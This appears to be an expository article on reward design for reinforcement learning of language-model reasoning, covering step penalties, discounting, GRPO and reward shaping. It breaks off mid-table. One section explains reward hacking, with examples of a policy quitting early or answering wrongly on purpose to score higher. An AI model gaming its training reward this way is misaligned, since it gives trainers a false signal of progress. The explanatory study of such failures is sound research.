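# Terminal rewards and step penalties in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, and how each can be misspecified

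## Reasoning as a sequence of rewarded decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its actions and updating it to make the actions that led to good scores more likely. Developers now use it to teach language models to work through problems in mathematics, code and science. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a long stretch of working, called its chain of thought.

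Whoever designs the training has to decide what to reward. The simplest choice is to reward only a final answer that passes a check, regardless of the steps that led to it. Another is to penalize every step, so that a short solution scores better than a long one. Many training setups do both.

### States, actions and steps

The usual formal description is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the current state holds everything that matters for what comes next. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines one for language models. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action is the next token. Each transition deterministically appends that token to the text. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way.

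One complete attempt, from prompt to final answer, is called an episode or, more commonly in this field, a rollout. In *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), a rollout ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches the length limit. A verifier, the program or model that checks the attempt, issues a reward only after the rollout ends. The environment does very little compared with one in robotics or a board game, because it doesn't respond until the model has finished writing.

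Some versions add a discount factor γ, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. *RL of Thoughts* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the return from step t as r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>t+2</sub> and so on. With γ = 1, the timing of a reward makes no difference. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps is worth about 0.37, so delay reduces the value of a reward even without an explicit step penalty.

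A step can be a token or some other unit of reasoning. *Tropical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets an action be a token, a reasoning step, a tool call or a reusable computation such as applying a theorem. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) divides the chain of thought into chunks of a fixed number of tokens, mainly because that is easy to do. *Policy Guided Tree Search for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2025) treats each sentence as a step, while *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) splits the reasoning at paragraph breaks. In *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026), each step is a pass that revises the model's internal vectors, so people can't read the steps.

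The choice of what counts as a step starts to matter once each step carries a penalty. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each step is penalized by 0.001, a 500-token solution written in ten paragraphs loses half the reward when steps are tokens, but only a hundredth when steps are paragraphs.

### Training the model, or training something that directs it

In most of this work, the language model is the policy. It produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which is all a policy has to do, so *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* (2025) treats the two terms as interchangeable. Training changes the model's weights, which can change any of its reasoning habits.

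The alternative is to freeze the language model and train a controller to choose its next step. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes this as giving control to an algorithm outside the language model. Li's controller is a small network that moves through a tree of partial solutions. It can expand (have the model write the next sentence), branch to an alternative sentence, backtrack a chosen number of levels, or terminate. Its state is the explored part of the tree.

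Hao and colleagues use an even smaller controller, which has 2,566 parameters and does not take the text as input. Its state consists of the frozen model's ratings of its own progress, from 1 to 3, on seven aspects, such as whether the calculation is right and how close the solution seems. The controller uses these ratings to pick one of five operations: reason one step, decompose, debate, refine or terminate.

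Other controllers are themselves language models. Xia and colleagues train one that reads the reasoning so far and the remaining token budget, picks a strategy such as plan, explore, check or conclude, and writes the phrase that opens the next paragraph ("Wait, let me verify"). *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a 4-billion-parameter controller whose only options are to let the frozen model continue, ask it to be concise, push it to skip ahead, or have it conclude. In both systems, a rollout contains text from two models, but only the controller's tokens count toward the update.

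A length penalty can change how a trained model reasons, down to the wording of each line, but when applied to a controller it can change only which instructions the controller gives and when it stops the reasoning. A controller can, however, be reused with a different model. Wen and colleagues trained theirs on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, then attached it to the larger Qwen3-14B without further training. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points and generated length fell by about half.

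### The two rewards

The terminal reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The average terminal reward over many rollouts is the probability that the policy solves the problem in one try, as *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) explains. The steps before the answer don't affect this reward, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a careful derivation.

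With a step penalty the reward becomes

$$R_\lambda = R - \lambda T,$$

where T is the number of steps and λ the price of one. On average the policy now earns its success probability minus λ times its expected number of steps. Take tokens as the unit and λ = 0.0002. A correct answer in 1,000 tokens earns 0.8 and a correct answer in 3,000 earns 0.4. A wrong answer after 3,000 tokens earns −0.6, and a wrong answer after 500 earns −0.1. So the charge also ranks the failures, and it ranks quick ones above slow ones. (This kind of penalty differs from potential-based shaping, a family of added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged.)

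Real systems rarely use this formula unmodified. Li subtracts 0.1 for expanding, 0.2 for branching, 0.5 for backtracking and nothing for terminating, and adds a quality score for each reasoning step and a reward at the end. *Learning to Refine Hidden States* weighs a fixed penalty for each refinement pass against how much that pass improved the model's prediction. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026) subtracts penalties for tokens and waiting time from a weighted sum that includes success and a verifier's score. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a binary reward with an adjustment that favours early solutions.

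Wen and colleagues reward brevity only in rollouts that reach the right answer, so their bonus works like a correct-only length penalty. Among the correct attempts at a problem, the shortest gets a full bonus, the longest gets none, and the rest fall in between according to length. Every wrong attempt gets the same negative reward, regardless of length.

### From a reward to an update

A verifier gives a verdict and no directions. Nothing in a 0 tells the trainer which weights to change. The policy gradient gets around this by working with the probabilities of what the model actually wrote: sample some rollouts, score them, then shift the weights so that the tokens in high-scoring rollouts become more probable. In the form that *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) uses,

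$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the expected reward, x for the prompt and y<sub>t</sub> for the t-th token. Moving the weights along the gradient of the log-probability makes that token more likely. The advantage A<sub>t</sub> sets how far to move them, and a negative value reverses the direction. In REINFORCE, the simplest version, A<sub>t</sub> is the rollout's reward and is the same for every token.

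With a 0/1 reward, each update raises the probability of correct rollouts, while wrong ones contribute nothing, which makes learning noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, roughly equal to the expected reward. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on the rollout itself, this reduces the noise without changing the average gradient.

An older method, PPO, trains a second network about as large as the policy to predict that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

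$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}.$$

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026) give a shortcut for the standard deviation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With k correct rollouts out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √3/4, or about 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This gives 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, for the correct rollout and −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58, for each wrong one. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, whether the line it belongs to is good or bad.

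| Correct out of 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The update strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. When all four rollouts receive the same reward, the problem contributes no update. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so when one rollout in four succeeds, the success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Xia and colleagues train their controller with Dr. GRPO, as do Wen and colleagues.

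### How checked answers became the usual signal

In *DeepSeekMath*, the February 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, the Chinese company DeepSeek scored rollouts with a learned reward model rather than a checker. This second network was trained to judge answers, using labels that came from checking answers by rule. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose moderately, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

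In November 2024, *Tulu 3* presented a family of open models and their full training recipe, which added a final stage called "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards". The name is still used, usually shortened to RLVR.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained without any human-written examples of reasoning. DeepSeek used rules to score its output, comparing mathematics answers with the known answer and running code against a set of test cases. With 16 rollouts per question, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the reward as 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, which is nearly right but omits an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning inside the proper tags. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning researcher quoted in Gibney's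 *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), said R1 had "kick-started a revolution".

R1-Zero's answers also kept getting longer during training, although no part of the reward was given for length. Long reasoning costs money to generate, and Xia and colleagues complain that much of it consists of redundant derivations and repeated self-checks. These problems explain the interest in step penalties.

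DeepSeek's team did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models become targets of reward hacking in large training runs. They used one for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage, because longer use also risked reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) interprets this order as a deliberate choice to delay the softer rewards until the reasoning was solid.

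### Misspecification, hacking and failure to learn

Runs can end badly for quite different reasons, and the repairs differ, so "reward hacking" does not describe them all.

Reward misspecification is a gap between the behavior a reward formula favors and what the designer wants. It is a property of the formula, so it exists before training starts. Xia and colleagues describe an example in which they wanted a controller that solves questions within a token budget. The obvious reward is correctness minus a penalty for exceeding the budget. Under that reward, a controller that hasn't yet solved a question risks the penalty by continuing but avoids it by giving up early. They call this a "perverse incentive" and address it by penalizing wrong attempts for unused budget as well as for exceeding the budget. But on a hopeless question, the controller then gets the highest reward by using almost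 exactly the whole budget.

Reward hacking is behaviour by a policy that raises the trained reward while the intended objective stagnates or falls. In the example above, the controller would be hacking the reward if it had actually learned to quit early. A misspecified reward can remain harmless for a long time, because the policy gradient only reinforces behaviour that appears in the sampled rollouts. Verifiers can have similar gaps that let a wrong answer pass.

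Sometimes the reward is correct and the policy still doesn't improve. The top row of the table shows the simplest case, where four wrong answers produce no update. Bay and Yearick put the chance that a group of G answers is unanimous, either all right or all wrong, at p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>, where p is the policy's success rate on the problem. The chance is about 66% for groups of eight on a problem the policy solves 5% of the time. Across the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset, they find that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous.

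*Improving RL Exploration for LLM Reasoning through Retrospective Replay* (2025) describes a subtler version of this problem. A rollout with the right idea and one mistake fails the check just as a nonsensical one does, so training gradually makes the promising approach less likely. The check correctly fails both, so redefining success wouldn't help, though more samples or easier problems might.

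A designer can distinguish reward hacking from a failure to learn by tracking the trained reward alongside an independent measure of the intended outcome. If the reward climbs while the other measure stalls, the policy is probably exploiting a gap between them. If neither moves, the policy isn't learning. A step penalty makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a drop in the number of steps T can raise R − λT even while accuracy falls. Whether that counts as hacking depends on whether λ reflects how much accuracy the designer was willing to give up for fewer steps.

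## What each reward asks for when fully optimised

The accuracy traded away at a given λ is easiest to work out if we assume that training always finds the policy with the highest expected reward.

Under a terminal reward alone, the optimal policy is the most accurate one, however long its answers are. Rambling lowers the reward only when it prevents a correct final answer, either because the model hits the length limit or because it reaches a correct result and then replaces it with a wrong one.

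Researchers disagree about how often that replacement happens. *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cut reasoning models off at every sentence boundary and picked the best stopping point in hindsight. Average accuracy rose by 8%, with 72% fewer thinking tokens. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) found smaller gains even with an ideal stopping rule, at most 1.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for a 7-billion one. It reports that accuracy falls as the token budget grows only because the mix of unfinished attempts changes, while the attempts still running keep or improve their answers. Hindsight may explain part of the disagreement, since choosing the best of many stopping points also counts lucky guesses that no real policy could have picked in advance. The terminal reward therefore probably gives a policy only a weak incentive to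 stop early.

### When another step is worth its price

With a penalty of λ per step, a policy should continue only while the expected gain in success exceeds λ times the expected number of extra steps. Steps already taken don't affect this choice, because their penalty is the same whatever the policy does next.

Take two problems, each at a point where the policy could answer now or keep working.

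| | Success if it answers now | Success if it continues | Extra steps | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.50/10 = 0.05 |
| Problem B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.20/40 = 0.005 |

With λ = 0.02, continuing on A earns 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, more than the 0.20 for answering now. Continuing on B earns 0.25 − 0.80 = −0.55, less than the 0.05 for a guess. The best policy therefore works on A as it would with no penalty, but guesses immediately on B.

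Giving up on B is the right choice if saving a step really is worth 0.02 of a correct answer, because forty steps produce an average of 0.2 correct answers on B and two on four problems like A. But a designer who only wanted to trim padding, and still wanted the hard problems solved, has misspecified the reward. The same λ has to discourage waste on easy problems and permit effort on hard ones. Keeping the policy working on B requires λ to be below 0.005, which makes the total penalty for ten useless steps on A less than 0.05.

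The rule also has to look further ahead than the next step. Suppose success on A stays at 0.20 for nine steps and jumps to 0.70 on the tenth. A policy that weighed each step separately would quit at once. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, handle this by treating reasoning as an optimal stopping problem, in which the value of a partial solution s is

$$V(s) = \max\bigl\{\,p(s),\; \mathbb{E}[V(s') - \lambda\,\ell(s')]\,\bigr\}.$$

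Here p(s) is the probability that an answer given now is correct, s′ is the partial solution after one more paragraph, and ℓ(s′) is the number of tokens in that paragraph. The policy stops when the first term is at least as large as the second. The second term accounts for every later chance to stop because it contains V again.

Many early-stopping methods use a simpler test and stop once the model's estimated chance of being right passes a fixed threshold. No such threshold works for both A and B. At λ = 0.02, the policy should stop on B, where it is 5% likely to be right, and continue on A, where it is 20% likely. Any threshold low enough to stop B also stops A. Ehab and colleagues prove that the loss from using a fixed threshold can be arbitrarily large. Their proof uses two states in which the model currently has the same small chance of being right, but one is a single token away from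 certain success and the other leads into a long attempt that fails.

They attached a small trained policy to frozen reasoning models and let it decide after each paragraph whether to stop. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it cut the average reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, from 1,219 tokens to 496, while accuracy slipped from 88.7% to 88.0%. On the much harder AIME problems, it cut only 7% of the tokens, and accuracy fell by about a point. That is roughly how the rule should behave. The results were less encouraging on a model that other researchers had already trained for brevity. On the MATH-500 problems, the chosen policy removed a quarter of the tokens without reducing accuracy, but on AIME it removed more than half and accuracy fell from 44.4% to 36.9%, which looks a lot like problem B.

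### Charging only for correct answers

If a penalty of 0.02 per step applies only to rollouts that end in a correct answer, a policy that succeeds with probability p after T more steps has an expected reward of p(1 − 0.02T). With a discount factor γ instead of the penalty, its expected reward is pγ<sup>T</sup>.

| Reward | A: answer now | A: continue | B: answer now | B: continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
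| Terminal reward only | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Step penalty, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Correct-only penalty, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Discount, γ = 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

For B, continuing now ties with stopping under the correct-only penalty and is clearly better under the discount, because three quarters of the attempts fail even after forty more steps. An ordinary step penalty subtracts 0.80 from every attempt, while the correct-only penalty subtracts it only from the quarter that succeed. That averages 0.20 per attempt, which exactly cancels the gain from continuing.

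The discount also differs from a step penalty in more than size. At γ = 0.98, where each step reduces the reward by about 2%, continuing on B is still worth 0.11. But a step penalty of 0.01, half the original penalty, still makes the policy quit.

A discount also measures improvement differently. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* gives the rule for a controller that decides how much of a model's reasoning to use before acting, in a setting where success means choosing the action that the full reasoning would have led to. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) shows that stopping at step t₂ rather than at an earlier step t₁ is worthwhile if and only if

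$$\log p_2 - \log p_1 \;\ge\; (t_2 - t_1)(-\log\gamma).$$

Under discounting, the number of extra steps worth taking therefore depends on the ratio of the two success probabilities, whereas under an ordinary step penalty it depends on their difference. At γ = 0.99, raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.25 justifies up to 160 extra steps, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.70 justifies up to 33. A step penalty of 0.02 allows up to ten in both cases.

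Dai (2022) points out in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* that discounting is equivalent in expectation to a process that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ and gives no reward afterwards. With γ = 0.99, each extra step therefore carries a 1% risk of losing any reward the model could have received by answering immediately. On a problem where a guess is almost certainly wrong, the model has very little expected reward to lose by continuing.

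Under the linear correct-only penalty, a correct answer scores below zero after more than 50 steps at 0.02 each, so a policy would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. The length bonus of Wen and colleagues avoids this by ranking even the longest correct answer above a wrong one. The linear penalty also makes past steps affect whether the policy should keep working. If it has already spent ten steps on B, a guess is worth 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and forty more steps are worth nothing, so guessing is now better, though the two options were tied before those ten steps. With a discount, past steps shrink the value of both options by the same factor, so the decision stays the same.

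Penalising steps only in successful attempts, though, gives the policy no reason to stop on a problem it can't solve, since its reward is zero whether it stops at once or writes 10,000 more tokens. The ordinary step penalty is the only one of these rewards that favours stopping there. Failed attempts use as much computing time as successful ones, so a designer who cares about total computing time has a good reason to penalise steps in both.

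### Why a step penalty is not harmless shaping

A designer might hope that a small, regular charge only guides learning and leaves the best policy where it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards have that property. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Whenever the policy moves from state s to state s′, add

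$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The same policies are then optimal with or without the added reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the optimal policies, unless one makes further assumptions about the decision process.

The theorem addresses a problem that has occurred in practice. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper, cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the shaping reward is based on a potential and there is no discounting, the penalty for riding away equals the reward for riding back, so a loop adds nothing to the total reward.

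The same cancellation proves the theorem. Add up the extra rewards over a rollout of T steps. Each intermediate state contributes its potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting potential depends only on the prompt, so no policy can change it. The final term causes trouble because the policy influences where and when the rollout ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that Φ must therefore be zero at every state where a rollout stops, including when a time limit cuts it short. In his counterexample, one exit gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the policy takes the exit with no reward. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) give a version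 for problems of fixed length that subtracts the leftover potential at the last step, and credit Evan Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

A step penalty nearly meets these conditions. When the state is the whole text so far, it determines how many steps the policy has taken. If γ = 1 and Φ is −λ times that number, every step changes the potential by −λ, which is exactly the penalty. The only condition it fails is that the potential must be zero at the end, since after T steps it is −λT. To correct this, the designer would have to add λT to the reward at the end, and then the penalty would have no effect on the total.

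With discounting, a cost of c per step adds up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(-c) \;=\; -\frac{c}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \gamma^T\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term on the right is a constant, so it can't affect the choice of policy. The second is a bonus of c/(1 − γ) for stopping, which shrinks the longer the policy waits. The policy gets this bonus whether its answer is right or wrong. Müller and Kudenko (2025) make the same point in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They note that a constant reward at every step is equivalent to a constant potential, and that it can change the best policy in tasks that end because the potential isn't zero at the end.

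With c = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is 2, twice the reward for a correct answer. Leaving out the constant, an immediate wrong answer is worth 2 and a correct answer after T steps is worth 3 × 0.99<sup>T</sup>, which drops below 2 at the 41st step. A policy that is certain to solve a problem in 41 steps would therefore do better by answering immediately, even incorrectly.

Some methods add a stopping bonus explicitly. Song and colleagues' stopping rule compares the probability of the end-of-thinking marker with that of the most likely alternative, and they show that this amounts to giving the marker a reward bonus. The designer at least chooses the size of this bonus directly.

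### When the two rewards agree

Step costs make the most sense in a stochastic shortest path problem, where an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost and its actions have uncertain outcomes. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the standard conditions. At least one policy must reach the goal with certainty from every state, and any policy that might never reach it must have infinite expected cost.

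If every available policy reaches a correct answer and only the number of steps varies, the terminal reward and the step penalty can't conflict. All the policies earn the same terminal reward, so the one with the fewest expected steps is optimal whatever the value of λ. One example is a search through a finite list of candidates, with a checker that allows another try after each failure and no option to quit.

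Discounting also favours shorter paths in this case, but unlike a step penalty, it favours variable path lengths over a fixed length with the same average. A step penalty ranks a policy that always takes 50 steps equally with one that takes 10 or 90 with equal probability, because both average 50. At γ = 0.99, the fixed-length policy earns 0.605 and the variable one about 0.655, because each additional step reduces the discounted reward by less than the step before it.

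A language model usually gets one final answer, which can be wrong, so the guarantee fails. Kolobov and colleagues deal with such problems by putting a price D on failure. The agent pays D and gives up whenever the expected cost of carrying on reaches that amount. The reward R − λT contains the same bargain. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}[T] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,P(\text{failure}),$$

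so λ = 0.02 prices a failure at 50 steps. Continuing on B costs 40 + 0.75 × 50 = 77.5 steps, and guessing costs 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. On A the figures are 25 and 40, which is why the policy continues.

Once D passes some finite threshold, the best policies reach the goal as often as possible, and cost matters only when choosing among policies that reach it equally often. For B that threshold is 200 steps, the inverse of its break-even λ. Below the threshold, this is no longer guaranteed. Kolobov and colleagues give an example with D = 4 in which one action always reaches the goal at a cost of 3, and another costs 1 but fails half the time. Both have an expected cost of 3, so a cost-minimising agent has no reason to choose the reliable one. They know of no principled way to pick D in advance, though 500 was high enough on all their test problems.

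A rule that puts success first must still specify which runs' steps count when two policies succeed equally often. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes one criterion that maximises success and then minimises cost, and a variant that also counts the cost of failed runs up to the point where the goal became unreachable. A discounted terminal reward does not count steps in failed runs.

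### Discounting the terminal reward

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, apply the shortest-path view to reasoning with a verifier. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ<sup>K</sup>, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and argue that a γ close enough to 1 shortens answers without reducing accuracy.

Let p be a policy's probability of success, L the average length of its successful rollouts, and ε = 1 − γ. For small ε its expected reward is approximately

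$$p\,\bigl(1 - \varepsilon(L - 1)\bigr).$$

As ε shrinks, any difference in p eventually outweighs the length term. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L is better. A policy that is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1 is called Blackwell optimal. So a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies that share it, the shortest correct solutions.

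The argument also requires that such a policy exist, which Ayoub and colleagues prove for the case of finitely many policies. The difference in expected reward between any two policies is a polynomial in γ, so it can change sign only finitely many times. After the last sign change, the ranking stays fixed up to γ = 1.

They then trained four models with GRPO, with and without the discount. Some of the results:

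| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted → discounted | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% → 91.1% | 218 → 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% → 81.1% | 125 → 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% → 64.6% | 491 → 385 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% → 61.0% | 1,134 → 716 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% → 35.7% | 1,060 → 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% → 59.5% | 737 → 582 |

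Discounting consistently shortens the answers, and accuracy mostly holds, partly because of how γ was chosen. The reported run is the one with the shortest answers among the discounted runs whose training accuracy matched or beat that of the undiscounted run. This is a sensible way to tune a system, but it selects for the outcome that the theory predicts. The gains of about ten points on AMC, a school mathematics competition, are harder to connect with the theory because, by definition, no policy can be more accurate on the training problems than the best one under the undiscounted reward. Either the undiscounted runs had not reached that optimum, or the shorter reasoning carried over better to new problems.

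The conditions of the proof hold only loosely in practice. A model's weights can vary continuously, so training chooses among infinitely many policies. Suppose a policy can shorten its solutions by 50x tokens while lowering its chance of success by x², for any x between 0 and 1. For every γ below 1, the best x is about 25(1 − γ), which is tiny but never zero, so no Blackwell-optimal policy exists. Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by considering the model as they test it, always choosing its most likely next token, which leaves finitely many policies. However, training optimises the model when it samples its tokens at random.

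They also derive a bound on how close to 1 the discount factor γ has to be, but it is far too strict to use. For a problem with ten states, deterministic transitions and a single starting point, 1 − γ must be below roughly 10<sup>−154</sup>. Language generation has far more states, because every possible partial text is one. The bound covers the worst case, so a much larger 1 − γ may well be safe, but the bound doesn't help in choosing one.

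A cruder guarantee avoids both difficulties. If no rollout can exceed H tokens, a discount removes at most a fraction 1 − γ<sup>H</sup> of the reward, so the optimal policy's accuracy is at least γ<sup>H</sup> times the best achievable. This holds for any set of policies. Similarly, under a step penalty, the optimal policy's accuracy is at most λH below the best achievable.

Ayoub and colleagues go further and call a small penalty per token equivalent to discounting. Both do put accuracy first when they are very small. But the penalty per token also counts the length of failed rollouts, so the two can rank equally accurate policies differently and, when large enough to affect accuracy, can favour opposite actions, as they do on problem B.

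Ayoub and colleagues also varied the discount for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, with 1 − γ between zero and 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> and a limit of 1,536 tokens. Stronger discounts shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy, and they attribute the loss to discounting too aggressively. At the strongest setting, however, the discount can remove at most 0.08% of the reward, so the optimal policy would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Any larger loss must come from training. GRPO, for example, can magnify such tiny differences in reward because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

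## How a model learns from a reward given only at the end

Training approaches the optimal policy through many small updates, each computed from a few rollouts, and may never reach it. When the reward comes only at the end, each rollout contributes one reward value to the update, regardless of how many tokens it contains.

### One verdict for every token

In the earlier example, one rollout out of four was correct, so GRPO gave every token in it an advantage of +1.73 and every token in the other three an advantage of −0.58. If one of those three sets up the right equation and then drops a minus sign, the update makes the sign error less likely. It also makes the right equation less likely, because its tokens have the same advantage as the error.

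Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, estimated how much correct work gets discouraged this way. They located the first error in each of 3,000 incorrect rollouts from training. In 88% of the rollouts, at least one correct step came before the error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. They also restarted a model from the correct openings of its own failed attempts at 30 competition problems. The model had failed eight of these problems in all 32 original attempts, but solved each of the eight at least once from a restart. Part of that may be luck, because the model got another 32 tries from every failed rollout with a usable opening.

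The unfairness partly cancels out. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so if all four rollouts begin with the same line, one advantage of +1.73 and three of −0.58 leave that line's probability about the same. More generally, a step becomes more likely if the rollouts containing it succeed more often than average. If a model draws a diagram in half its attempts and solves 30% of those but only 10% of the rest, its overall success rate is 20%. Before division by the standard deviation, drawing a diagram then has an average advantage of +0.10, and skipping it has −0.10. The average over many rollouts therefore favors steps that help, but a single rollout gives very little evidence about which of its steps mattered.

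PPO's value network could in principle do better by predicting success from each partial solution and crediting the step where the prediction changes. But the network has to learn those predictions from the same verdicts. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *WEIR*, write out the algebra for a model that acts over several turns. With no discounting, and with PPO's averaging parameter also set to 1, the value V that the network should predict at turn t has the target

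$$V(h_t) + \sum_{j=t}^{T}\bigl[r_j + V(h_{j+1}) - V(h_j)\bigr] = R,$$

where h<sub>t</sub> is the history up to turn t, r<sub>j</sub> is the reward at turn j and the value after the last turn is zero. The intermediate predictions cancel, so every turn of a failed rollout has a target of 0 and every turn of a successful one has a target of 1.

### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Although every token in a rollout has the same advantage, tokens in different rollouts can carry different weights. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over the group. Leaving out some safeguards against large updates, the gradient is the group's average of

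$$\frac{A_i}{\ell_i}\,\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens in rollout i and the sum runs over those tokens. A token in a 500-token failure with an advantage of −0.58 has a weight of about −0.0012, and a token in a 5,000-token failure has a tenth of that.

If a model can either answer at once and fail after 500 tokens, or write "Wait" and fail after 5,000, the update discourages both options, but it discourages the immediate answer ten times as strongly. The probabilities of the two options must sum to one, so "Wait" becomes more likely even though it didn't help. Among correct rollouts, the bias instead favours short ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on correct rollouts therefore tends to shorten answers, while training only on wrong ones lengthens them.

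*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and suggested that it might explain some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers. It found the same division by length in several open-source implementations of PPO, where the practice predates GRPO. Dr. GRPO, the variant that also drops the standard deviation, instead divides by a constant, the maximum number of tokens allowed in a rollout, so that tokens with the same advantage have the same weight.

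*Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, uses a different correction, taken from a method called DAPO, that divides by the total number of tokens in the group. This gives every token in a group equal weight, but a token from a group of long rollouts still counts for less than one from a group of short rollouts.

Answers can still get longer after either correction, and sometimes they should, because longer attempts may succeed more often. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) suggests switching to Dr. GRPO when responses gradually get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

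### Groups that produce no update

Subtracting the chance of a unanimous group from 1 gives the chance that a group of 16 produces an update:

$$1 - (1-p)^{16} - p^{16}.$$

The table gives this chance for three group sizes.

| Success rate p | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 15% | 47% |
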